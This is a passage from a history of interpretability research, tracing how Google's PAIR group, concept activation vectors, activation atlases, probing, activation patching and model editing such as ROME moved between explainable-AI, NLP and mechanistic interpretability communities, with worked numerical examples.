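Philanthropic funding for work on models' internals has continued. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research includes model transparency, adversarial machine learning and misbehaviour in language models among its topics. Open Philanthropy also gave $737,000 over two years to a group led by Atticus Geiger, an academic who researches causal abstraction, for interpretability research, teaching materials and mentoring.

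DARPA still pays for explainability, but now combines it with verification. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes a programme that offers up to $2 million per project for systems that join machine learning to automated reasoning, so that people can both follow and check the systems' conclusions.

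## How did Google's visualization researchers connect the two communities?

Google funded both kinds of research, and some of its employees did both. In July 2017 Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who led a data visualization group there, launched People + AI Research (PAIR). It had 12 full-time staff, according to Engadget's *Google's 'PAIR' project wants AI and humans to get along* (2017). In *PAIR* (2017), Wattenberg and Viégas wrote that the group would study the "human side" of AI for engineers, professionals such as doctors and farmers, and everyday users. Explainable AI had much the same audiences, and the announcement did not mention dangers from advanced AI.

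But the founders already had ties to Olah's circle. In 2016, before Distill formally launched, they wrote an article for it with Ian Johnson, who later worked with Olah on *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (ML Anthology, *Johnson, Ian*).

### Tools for looking at models

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, appeared a month before PAIR. The user chooses how much noise to add, and Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values. They also advised capping the highest 1 percent of values in the map, because a few extreme pixels can leave the rest almost black. This advice is useful, but it also shows that much of a map's appearance depends on choices made by the person drawing it.

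According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), the noise can push pixels outside the possible range of brightness, so the average includes gradients for images that could not exist. This happens about half of the time when a pixel is already as bright as possible. If brightness were spread evenly over the range and the noise were 15 percent of it, about 12 percent of the noisy values would fall outside. *AdaptGrad* reports up to 12.6 percent in its experiment.

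PAIR also built software that let people examine a model without writing code. In the What-If Tool, released in 2018, a user could change one value in a loan application and see whether the prediction changed. The tool could also find the most similar record in the data that received a different prediction. Because that record was real, it avoided some of the impossible changes that counterfactual explanations can include. UXPA Boston's biography of the tool's designer, *Mahima Pushkarna*, lists Disney and GoPro among the companies that used her tools.

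The Language Interpretability Tool followed in 2020, with Ian Tenney among its creators. It put saliency maps, edited sentences, and pictures of a language model's internal representations side by side, so an engineer could check a suspicion in several ways. Both tools mainly helped people find and test faults, and were not designed to recover a network's algorithm.

### How concept activation vectors work

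Doctors do not think in pixels, and a neuron's activation means nothing to them either. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to ask a network about ideas that people already use, such as stripes. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), has five steps:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random photographs.
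2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface in activation space. The vector at right angles to that surface, pointing towards the striped examples and scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v.
4. For each image x of a zebra, compute the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) is the layer's activations and h the "zebra" score computed from them. S(x) is positive if moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the score.
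5. Divide the number of zebra images with a positive S(x) by the number of all zebra images. This is the TCAV score.

In the nine-pixel classifier, for example, a vertical bar produces activations of 2 in neuron V and 0 in neuron H, and a horizontal bar produces the reverse. A classifier that separates the two has the normal vector (1, −1)/√2. The "vertical" score is V minus H, so its gradient is (1, −1), and the directional derivative is (1 + 1)/√2, or about 1.4. This is positive, so moving towards the concept "vertical bar" raises the "vertical" score, as expected.

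Suppose someone tests 100 zebra images and 90 have a positive derivative for stripes, giving a TCAV score of 0.9. A meaningless direction can easily score this high, even though 90 heads in 100 coin tosses would almost never happen by chance, because the images aren't independent as coin tosses are. The network's zebra score may rise in similar directions for all zebras, so a meaningless direction can have a positive derivative for nearly all of them, or for hardly any.

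Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random photographs each time. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. With ten runs and invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

| Concept | Average score | Standard deviation | t = (average − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.90 | 0.05 | 25.3 |
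| Random photographs | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.2 |

Stripes pass the test easily, unlike random photographs. But with this much variation, about one random concept in ten would score 0.9 or more in a single run, so the consistency of the score matters as much as its size. In a real network, the test ruled out a "dotted" direction that had appeared important for recognizing zebras.

The score counts only the sign of a concept's effect on each image. If stripes raised the zebra score by a tiny amount in every image, the result would be a perfect 1.0. It therefore shows how consistently a concept pushes the answer but gives little indication of how strongly.

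### What the concept scores revealed

Kim and colleagues tested the method in a case where they knew the answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word written on it. Depending on the network, the word always, sometimes or never matched the picture. The researchers then removed the words and measured accuracy. If accuracy stayed high, the network had relied on the picture.

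TCAV scores closely matched these results, but saliency maps did not help people reach them. Fifty online workers looked at maps made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad and judged whether the picture or the word mattered more. They were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. Kim, Viégas and Wattenberg had helped invent SmoothGrad, so they were reporting a poor result for their own method.

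In two widely used image classifiers, TCAV linked the concept "female" to the class "apron". In a model that graded diabetic eye disease, TCAV showed that one type of aneurysm influenced the "mild" grade, although doctors associate that sign with a more severe grade. The model often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. A doctor could use this finding to ask for a correction without learning anything about the model's weights.

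Concept vectors drew on work from both communities. Like probes, they use a network's internal activations. The researchers checked each vector by generating images that strongly activated it, and they thanked Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert for the code.

### Sliders for pathologists

Cai, who had worked on TCAV, used the vectors in a search tool called SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours). A pathologist who is unsure about a biopsy often looks for similar images from earlier patients. A network can find them by turning each image into a list of 128 numbers and returning the images whose lists are closest to the biopsy's. But in early sessions with three pathologists, Cai, Reif and colleagues found that two images can be similar in ways that have no bearing on the diagnosis (*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, 2019).

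They added three controls. A pathologist could crop the image to the part that mattered, mark good results to get more like them, or move a slider for a concept such as "fused glands". The slider simply adds the concept vector to the search:

q′ = q + 0.5v,

where q is the list of numbers for the original image and 0.5 the slider's position. Two pathologists labelled 100 images to create the vectors, though about 20 labelled examples gave nearly the same direction.

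The researchers first checked that the controls worked. Pathologists who didn't know which results came from the refined search rated how strongly a concept was present on a scale of 1 to 7. The sliders raised the average rating from 2.6 to 5.4.

Twelve pathologists tested the tool in other sessions, one pathologist per session. Each examined six prostate images on which earlier experts had disagreed, using SMILY for three and an ordinary ranked list of similar images for the other three.

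| Average rating from 1 to 7 | SMILY | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for the diagnosis | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort required | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Trust in the system's capability | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Trust in its benevolence | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Willingness to use it in practice | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All 12 participants preferred SMILY, but they were not significantly more accurate in their diagnoses with it, nor more confident. With 36 diagnoses per interface, the study could have detected only a large difference. Cai and colleagues said finding a subtle one would require a full clinical trial. Bansal and colleagues later found that people's ratings of an explanation poorly predicted how well they made decisions with it, so the participants' higher trust in SMILY is not evidence that it led to better medical decisions.

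Doctors also used the controls to test the algorithm. When the search returned something odd, they wondered whether the algorithm had made a mistake or had detected something they had missed. Some cropped out a gland they suspected was distorting the results and searched again. They designed these small experiments without any explanation of how the model worked. Cai and colleagues also saw a risk that a doctor might keep adjusting the search until it supported the diagnosis they already had in mind.

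The sliders also exposed a weakness of concept vectors, which can include things that their labels don't mention. When doctors turned down "fused glands", they expected to see separate glands but sometimes got images with no glands at all. The researchers fixed this by training the vector against examples of the opposite concept. At its highest setting, the slider also returned some harmless tissue with small dots that looked like very fused glands.

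### Activation atlases, from Google and OpenAI

In March 2019 Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong, Ludwig Schubert, Ian Johnson and Chris Olah published *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* in Distill. Olah and Schubert worked at OpenAI and the other three at Google.

None of the five appears to have belonged to PAIR, and neither the article nor the two companies' announcements mention the group. Google listed Carter as a software engineer at Google AI, SciPy's *Zan Armstrong* places her on Google's Accelerated Science team in 2018, and Johnson built tools for Google's designers. The connection to PAIR was personal, since Carter and Johnson had each written with Wattenberg before.

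To make an atlas, the researchers ran a million photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They arranged these activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and generated an image of what each average represented. One part of a map showed fur and animal heads, and another showed water and beaches.

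Such a map can reveal faults that nobody was looking for. One of the cells that supported "great white shark" showed something like a baseball, apparently because the network confused red stitching with a shark's teeth and gums. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale made the network classify it as a great white shark. The team tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and they worked about 40% of the time.

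OpenAI and Google presented the same work differently. In OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*, Olah and Schubert emphasised auditing networks and making sure they are safe where the stakes are high. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, on Google's blog, Carter (2019) hoped the atlases would make machine learning "more accessible and interpretable". In 2019 one method could evidently serve both purposes without its inventors having to agree on which mattered more.

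The atlases could take hours to compute and showed only what occurred in the chosen photographs. Two slightly different networks produced atlases that nobody could usefully compare.

### An illusion in BERT

People label a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), PAIR's founders and five Google colleagues found that this can be badly misleading in BERT, a Google language model. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to ones that began with a date, and in novels, to ones in which people took objects out of bags and pockets. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have been confident in their label, but the label would have depended on which collection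 they used.

The researchers tested 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons. For each, they took the ten sentences with the highest activation in one of four text collections. Two people then looked for a pattern without knowing whether the sentences had been chosen for high activation or at random.

| What the ten sentences were | Both people found a pattern |
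|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 80% |
| Highest for a random direction | 82% |
| Drawn at random | 14% |

The second row is the most damaging because a random direction looked as meaningful as a neuron, so finding a pattern was no evidence that the neuron was special. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The top ten sentences in a collection are often neighbours in BERT's activation space, and each collection occupies its own region of that space. Similarly, the easternmost ten houses in a town probably stand on the same street and look alike, but "east" doesn't mean that style of house, and the easternmost houses in another town will look different. The annotators also seem to have seen some patterns that weren't there, since they often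 disagreed.

Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. In a single collection, this was true of 23 to 30 percent of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7 percent for a random order. It was true in all four collections for only 1.9 percent of pairs, but chance alone would have produced almost none.

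Anyone who labels neurons, including circuits researchers, should treat a label from one dataset as a hypothesis, test it on other datasets, and compare it with labels for random directions. The result is limited because the "neurons" here were the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer gives for a whole sentence, and there is no strong reason to expect each of those to have its own meaning. Neurons in the middle of a network may have more consistent meanings, but the team looked at earlier layers only informally.

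Mechanistic researchers did take up the warning. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov and colleagues (2023) cite the BERT study and use "interpretability illusion" for a problem with activation patching. Changing a direction in activation space can alter a model's output by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the model normally relies on that direction. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that sensible explanations can count as illusions under this definition, but they credit the examples with advancing the field.

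### Chess, Othello and superposition

Several of the researchers behind these papers moved closer to mechanistic work. Been Kim joined researchers at DeepMind, Google's sister company, to study AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kim and colleagues used probes to find when in training, and in which layer, the network came to represent human concepts such as king safety. They detected many of these concepts even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game, but probes can't show that the program used them.

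Schut, Kim and colleagues later reversed the question in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that human players might not know, and used example positions to teach them to four grandmasters. All four did better on new positions afterwards, though practice may explain some of the gain. The experiment is close to the test that Daniel Filan had proposed for microscope AI.

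Wattenberg did the most to connect the two communities. By 2022 he and Viégas held posts at Harvard as well as Google, and that September he co-authored *Toy Models of Superposition* with Olah's team at Anthropic. A month later, he and Viégas published an Othello study, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), with colleagues at Harvard and elsewhere, including David Bau, who had reviewed the activation atlas article for Distill.

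The researchers trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves, without showing it a board or the rules, and it learned to predict legal moves almost without error. To test whether it kept track of the board or just memorized common sequences, they trained probes with a hidden layer to classify each square as empty, black or white. The probes' error rate was under 2 percent, compared with about 26 percent on a network with random weights. They then edited the activations so that the probe's output matched a different board, and the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board. This is much better evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the model used the information.

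Simple linear probes had failed, with errors of around 20 percent. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Wattenberg showed that the probes worked well if the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", because the model represented the board relative to the player about to move. A concept vector for "black" would have missed this, since the user would have supplied the wrong concept.

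### How much of a bridge was it?

Code, people and a way of thinking about networks moved easily between the two communities. TCAV and circuits research both treat directions in activation space as potentially meaningful, and by 2022 Wattenberg was working on that idea with Olah. But the exchange depended on very few people. Viégas and Wattenberg took part in SmoothGrad, TCAV, the pathology study, the BERT paper and the Othello experiments, so these five links between the communities are not fully independent.

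PAIR's habit of testing tools on their intended users spread much less to mechanistic research. *Zoom In* had set aside user studies as a way to judge circuits, and studies like the pathology one did not become standard in the field. In its best-known work, PAIR in turn rarely tried to explain a behaviour weight by weight, the way the analysis of the car detector circuit did.

Even the warning about random directions spread slowly. Four years after the BERT paper, Heap and colleagues still had to make a similar point about sparse autoencoders.

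PAIR was also slow to adopt safety as a motive. Dixon and Terry (2023), who led the group by then, still described its goal in *Responsible AI at Google Research* as making AI more understandable, "fun, and usable" for more people. The group has since moved to Google DeepMind, where one member, Asma Ghandeharioun, works on aligning AI with human values by studying the inner workings of language models, according to Google Research's *Asma Ghandeharioun*.

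## Which other people and methods crossed between the communities?

Several researchers besides Wattenberg worked with both communities, and not all of them moved towards mechanistic work. Methods crossed more easily than people, sometimes without credit to earlier work. For example, in his 2022 guide, Neel Nanda credited activation patching to a recent paper on editing facts in language models, although researchers in NLP interpretability had used it in 2020 to study gender bias.

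### Five careers

David Bau started with images. In 2017, as a doctoral student at MIT, he and his colleagues introduced network dissection, which labels the units of an image network automatically. People first outline objects, textures and colours in thousands of photographs. For each unit, a program marks the areas where the unit is most active and compares them with the outlines:

overlap = area inside both / area inside at least one.

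If a unit is highly active on 30 pixels and the outline of a lamp covers 50, with 20 pixels in both, they cover 60 pixels in total and their overlap is 20/60, or 0.33. Bau and his colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its overlap across the whole dataset exceeded 0.04. They could then compare networks by counting detectors, which would have taken far too long by hand. But the program could only find concepts that somebody had outlined.

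By 2020 Bau was editing networks as well as describing them. He and his colleagues changed one layer of an image generator so that it followed a new rule, such as drawing trees in place of tower tops. Two years later, at Northeastern University, he helped use the same mathematics to edit facts in a language model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges support from both DARPA's explainable AI programme and an Open Philanthropy alignment grant, so the research evidently suited both funders.

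Arvind Satyanarayan crossed in the other direction. After writing *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* with Olah, he worked at MIT on tools for users and published at CHI. In 2021 he, Harini Suresh and others proposed describing the people who need explanations by what they know and want to do, instead of by job title. In 2022 he and Angie Boggust, with two colleagues, presented Shared Interest, a tool that measures how much the region a saliency map highlights overlaps with the region a person considers important. Users can sort thousands of predictions by this overlap and look for correct ones that seem to rely on the background. The tool inherits the weaknesses of the saliency method, though, since a mismatch may result from an error in the map rather than in the model.

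Heap and colleagues adapted Julius Adebayo's randomization test to sparse autoencoders, but Adebayo did not take up circuits research. After finding that explanations often miss unknown faults, he co-founded Guide Labs, which builds models meant to be interpretable from the start. This approach is closer to Rudin's than to Olah's.

Ruth Fong worked in both communities at the same time. In 2017 she and Andrea Vedaldi, at Oxford, made saliency maps by searching for the smallest region whose removal changes a network's answer. The next year they found that most concepts inside networks needed several filters, and that many filters helped represent several concepts. *Zoom In* later made much the same point about directions and polysemantic neurons. In 2021 Fong published an interactive article with Olah, Vedaldi and Alexander Mordvintsev at the visualization workshop VISxAI. In 2023 she co-authored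 a CHI paper based on interviews with 20 users of a bird identification app, who mostly wanted information that would help them work with the app better, not technical details.

Peter Hase began with user studies. In 2020 he and Mohit Bansal tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's output, and found clear benefits in only a few cases, including LIME on tabular data. In 2021 he and Owen Shen summarized the explainability literature for AI safety readers. By then he was also studying how to edit what language models appear to believe. That work led him to test one of the main claims made for Bau's method.

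These five are a selection of people who crossed, so they can't show how common crossing was.

### Swapping one activation

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one detail. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses the task from the GPT-2 circuit study. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer should be "John". The researcher measures the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

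Suppose the clean run gives 3 and the corrupted run gives −1. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, but replaces one internal activation with its value from the clean run, and the result rises to 2. The patch has restored

(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 0.75

of the difference. If patching another activation gives only −0.6, it has restored 0.1. The first activation evidently carries most of the information about who gave the bag. The shares for different activations need not add up to 1, because the same information may pass through several of them.

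The experiment tests only the effect of what differs between the prompts. Both prompts call for a name, so it can't show how the model predicts that a name should come next.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run to see what breaks. The two experiments can give different results, so a researcher who runs only one could miss an important head. Suppose the model needs signals from heads A and B together. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run doesn't recover the answer, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A in the clean run makes the answer wrong. If either signal is enough, restoring A recovers the answer and corrupting A does nothing.

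### From drug trials to gender bias

The idea came from Judea Pearl's work on mediation in causal inference. A drug may affect a disease directly. It may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through the aspirin.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio became 31.5/2.4, or about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change:

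13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.

To measure the indirect effect of one head, they left "nurse" in the sentence and set only that head to the value it would have had with "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" and held the head at the value it had with "nurse". Researchers can run a model on the same sentence under any number of conditions, whereas one patient in a medical trial either took the drug or didn't.

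In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. Six of the first heads that the search selected were in two neighbouring layers. Many of the remaining heads reduced the effect, so the 10 could match the total without accounting for everything the others did. But the researchers also ran the analysis on a model with random weights, a kind of control that saliency researchers had lacked before 2018, and found no such pattern.

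They studied social bias, a concern of fairness researchers. They argued that probes can find information a language model never uses, and that tests of behaviour don't link the behaviour to anything inside the model. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the three joint lead authors and a founder of BlackboxNLP, later worked on the fact-editing paper with Bau, so the method reached that paper through a shared author as well as through citations.

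### Testing a whole algorithm

Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and their colleagues developed a related technique for a more ambitious purpose, checking whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They based the test on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applies the theory to trained networks.

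A researcher studying a network that adds three numbers might suspect that it adds the first two, stores the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds the third. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copies that group's activations from the second run into the first. If the suspicion is right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12, which is wrong for both problems. Getting 12 is much better evidence than finding that the neurons affect the output, because they could affect it in many ways that would not produce 12.

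Geiger and his colleagues call the swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. A later paper, *Causal Abstraction* (2023), presents the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. It also covers variables that a network spreads over many neurons. For these variables, the researcher converts the activations into new coordinates, swaps one or more of the coordinates, and converts back.

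This flexibility creates a problem because somebody has to choose the conversion. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that if researchers allow arbitrarily complicated conversions, they can match practically any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights got a perfect score for matching an algorithm for the task with John and Mary, even though they can't do the task. A high score is therefore evidence only if the researcher has restricted the conversion in advance and can defend the restriction. The result doesn't refute interchange interventions that use simple, linear conversions.

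### Editing a fact

Meng and colleagues used patching, which they called causal tracing, to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts. They ran the model normally on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and it predicted "Seattle". They ran it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the prediction. Then they repeated the noisy run while restoring one internal state at a time.

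Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. At that token, MLP layers contributed up to 6.6 points and attention up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

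They tested this by editing such a layer. They treated its weight matrix W as a memory in which a key k, representing the subject, retrieves a value Wk, representing what the model knows about it. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) makes the key for "Space Needle", k\*, retrieve a new value v\*, which leads to "Paris":

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*),

where C describes which keys commonly occur in text. Multiplying W′ by k\* cancels the fraction and leaves exactly v\*. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix, a key at right angles to k\* retrieves what it did before. Other keys change somewhat, and C keeps that interference small for common ones. Bau's group had worked out the underlying idea for image generators in 2020.

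Hase and others had noticed that earlier tests often used statements the model already rated as plausible, so the researchers made the test hard by inserting false statements that the model had rated as unlikely.

| GPT-2 XL | New fact preferred | Also when rephrased | Nearby facts still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
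| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning added the new fact to the model but damaged its stored facts about similar subjects. ROME largely avoided this damage. Volunteers found text generated after a ROME edit more consistent with the new fact, but less fluent, than text generated after a restricted form of fine-tuning.

Meng and colleagues took the success of these edits as confirmation that they had found where the facts are stored. In 2023 Hase tested this with Mohit Bansal, Been Kim and Asma Ghandeharioun. They found that the layer where tracing located a fact was almost no help in predicting which layer was best for editing it. Evidently, an edit can override a fact in a layer that doesn't store it. So two researchers known for work on explanations helped correct a claim about mechanisms.

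*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) adds that ROME's edits are narrower than they look. ROME can make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it scored much lower when the researchers used synonyms or reversed the statement. Meng and colleagues had already warned that the model stores a fact and its reverse separately, and had presented ROME as a research tool, not a practical way to update models. ROME is still an effective way to edit a fact, but its success is weak evidence about where the model stores knowledge.

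### Who got the credit

Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig's and Geiger's groups had both used patching in 2020, two years before ROME. In his write-up of attribution patching, Nanda names Vig and colleagues' paper as the earliest similar work he had seen and says he first came across patching in the ROME paper. Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2024) cites Vig and colleagues for the technique.

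Inconsistent terminology probably contributed to the mistake. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "interchange intervention", "causal tracing" and "resample ablation" as other names for activation patching. Someone who searched for one name could easily miss papers that used another.

Nanda's community also improved the method. ROME measured the probability of the right answer, which Nanda thinks can hide real effects. Suppose the log-odds of the right answer are 2 in the clean run, −8 in the corrupted run and −3 after a patch. The patch has restored half of the difference in log-odds. But the corresponding probabilities are 88, 0.03 and 4.7 percent, so it has restored only about 5 percent of the difference in probability. Nanda suspects this is why Meng and colleagues had to restore ten layers at a time when they studied MLP and attention layers,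 instead of looking at individual heads or neurons.

### Gradients come back

Attribution patching, the fast gradient-based approximation, comes from Nanda, who developed it in a project that began at Anthropic with Olah and others. It estimates all the patches at once as

(a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂S/∂a,

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. If an activation is 0.5 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run, and the gradient is 2, the estimated change is 1.5 × 2 = 3. This matches the earlier example, where the patch raised the score from −1 to 2.

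Patching each attention head at each position in GPT-2 XL takes 120,000 forward passes for a 100-token prompt. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which is about as much computation as four forward passes, so it is about 30,000 times as fast.

Like the attribution methods that saliency researchers had used on pixels, it multiplies a difference from some baseline by a gradient:

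| Method | Baseline | Compared with | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Zero | The input | At the input |
| Integrated gradients | Chosen by the user, often a black image | The input | Averaged along the path |
| Attribution patching | Activation in the corrupted run | Activation in the clean run | At the baseline |

Attribution patching therefore shares some of the problems of other gradient-based methods. In the earlier saturation example, a score rises in step with an activation until both reach 1, then stays at 1. If the activation is 0 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run, actually patching the clean activation into the corrupted run raises the score by 1. The gradient at 0 is 1, so attribution patching predicts an increase of 2. If the researcher starts from the clean run instead, the gradient is 0, so attribution patching predicts that the activation has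 no effect.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two kinds of failure in practice that made the estimate miss important components. One is similar to the saturation example and occurs when attention is saturated, so a small change has almost no effect but a large one would. They proposed a corrected version that is still fast. In the same year, Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Belinkov averaged the gradient along the path between the two runs, as integrated gradients do, and found circuits that matched the full model better. In the saturation example, this averaging gives the right answer, 2 × ½ = 1.

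A few years after Olah had set his work apart from saliency maps, his team was using the arithmetic behind some of them. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because attribution patching takes its baseline from a real prompt that differs in a known way, which gives the baseline a clear meaning. Nanda recommends using attribution patching's estimates to find promising activations, then patching those activations directly. He found the estimates fairly accurate for the outputs of single heads but poor for the residual stream, where a patch changes much more at once.

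Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used attribution patching to estimate the importance of every connection in a model and removed the least important ones. This beat all existing automated methods of finding circuits. They published the paper at BlackboxNLP in 2024, so a gradient method with roots in explainable AI reached the NLP community presented as mechanistic interpretability.

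### Probes and the logit lens

Probes made a simpler journey. NLP researchers used them for years before mechanistic researchers took them up, and *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that people now often class them as mechanistic. Their main problem came with them: a probe may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang's control, with its arbitrary labels, puts a number on this:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

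If a probe identifies parts of speech with 97 percent accuracy but also learns arbitrary labels with 92 percent accuracy, its selectivity is only 5 points. A simpler probe with accuracies of 95 and 70 percent would have a selectivity of 25 points and be better evidence about the model.

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. NLP researchers had begun to address this problem by 2018, when Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to change a language model's internal state and measured the effect on subject-verb agreement. The Othello researchers used much the same strategy four years later when they edited their model's internal representation of the board.

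Some ideas moved from the safety community to academia. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens on LessWrong. It takes the residual stream from the middle of a language model and multiplies it by W_U, the matrix that normally produces the final scores, to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Academic researchers adopted the idea and built on it, but they also criticized it, as they had criticized probes, for giving an incomplete causal explanation.

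### The complaint from NLP interpretability

Researchers in NLP interpretability had good reason to feel overlooked, because newcomers could reasonably be expected to find their work. The field had had a workshop since 2018 and a conference track since 2020. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) counted papers on interpretability and analysis at two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP. The number rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track they compared. Most citations to these papers came from outside the track.

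The complaints became public in 2023. Belinkov wrote that a paper on representation engineering, the method Hendrycks promotes, ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi thought a reported ability of language models was probably not new, but that current models were probably much better at it.

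These were social media posts, and Saphra and Wiegreffe, who collected them, come from the community that was complaining. But the record supports part of the complaint. Credit for patching was misplaced, and Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had already shown in 2016 that the vector for a word with several meanings is roughly a sum of vectors for each meaning. They called this superposition and used sparse coding to separate the meanings. *Toy Models of Superposition* and sparse autoencoders later dealt with much the same problem inside networks.

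The complaint is weaker as a criticism of the results. NLP researchers had already described individual attention heads, but the work on induction heads explained how two heads in different layers cooperate. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that this excited people in their community.

Some mechanistic researchers answered that their detailed accounts of mechanisms offered deeper insight than earlier work. Others considered it normal for two groups to study the same idea under different names, and said that a new description can be useful in itself. It may well be, but that doesn't justify leaving out the older ones. A reader pointed out that causal scrubbing, a method for testing circuits, resembled Geiger's work. One of the method's developers replied that the team had known that work well and considered it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it.

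Mechanistic researchers had not completely ignored the wider field either. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda recommends Lipton's critique and Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper to newcomers. The organizers of BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a 2023 panel to discuss the divide, and Nanda conceded there that his community had not engaged with the specialist NLP venues.

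Recruitment made the problem worse. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many newcomers entered interpretability through ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme that became an important route for people from outside machine learning. They had no reason to know the NLP literature unless a mentor pointed them to it.

### How far the methods have merged

Researchers from both communities now write and organize together. In the 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the safety organization Apollo Research wrote with Bau, Geiger and Wattenberg, and with Mor Geva, who had studied how language models store knowledge. Saphra, who had helped to document the dispute, is a co-author of the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues. That survey has a section on control tasks for probes and traces sparse autoencoders back to decades of research on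 sparse coding. It gives newcomers much more of the history than a guide from 2022 would have.

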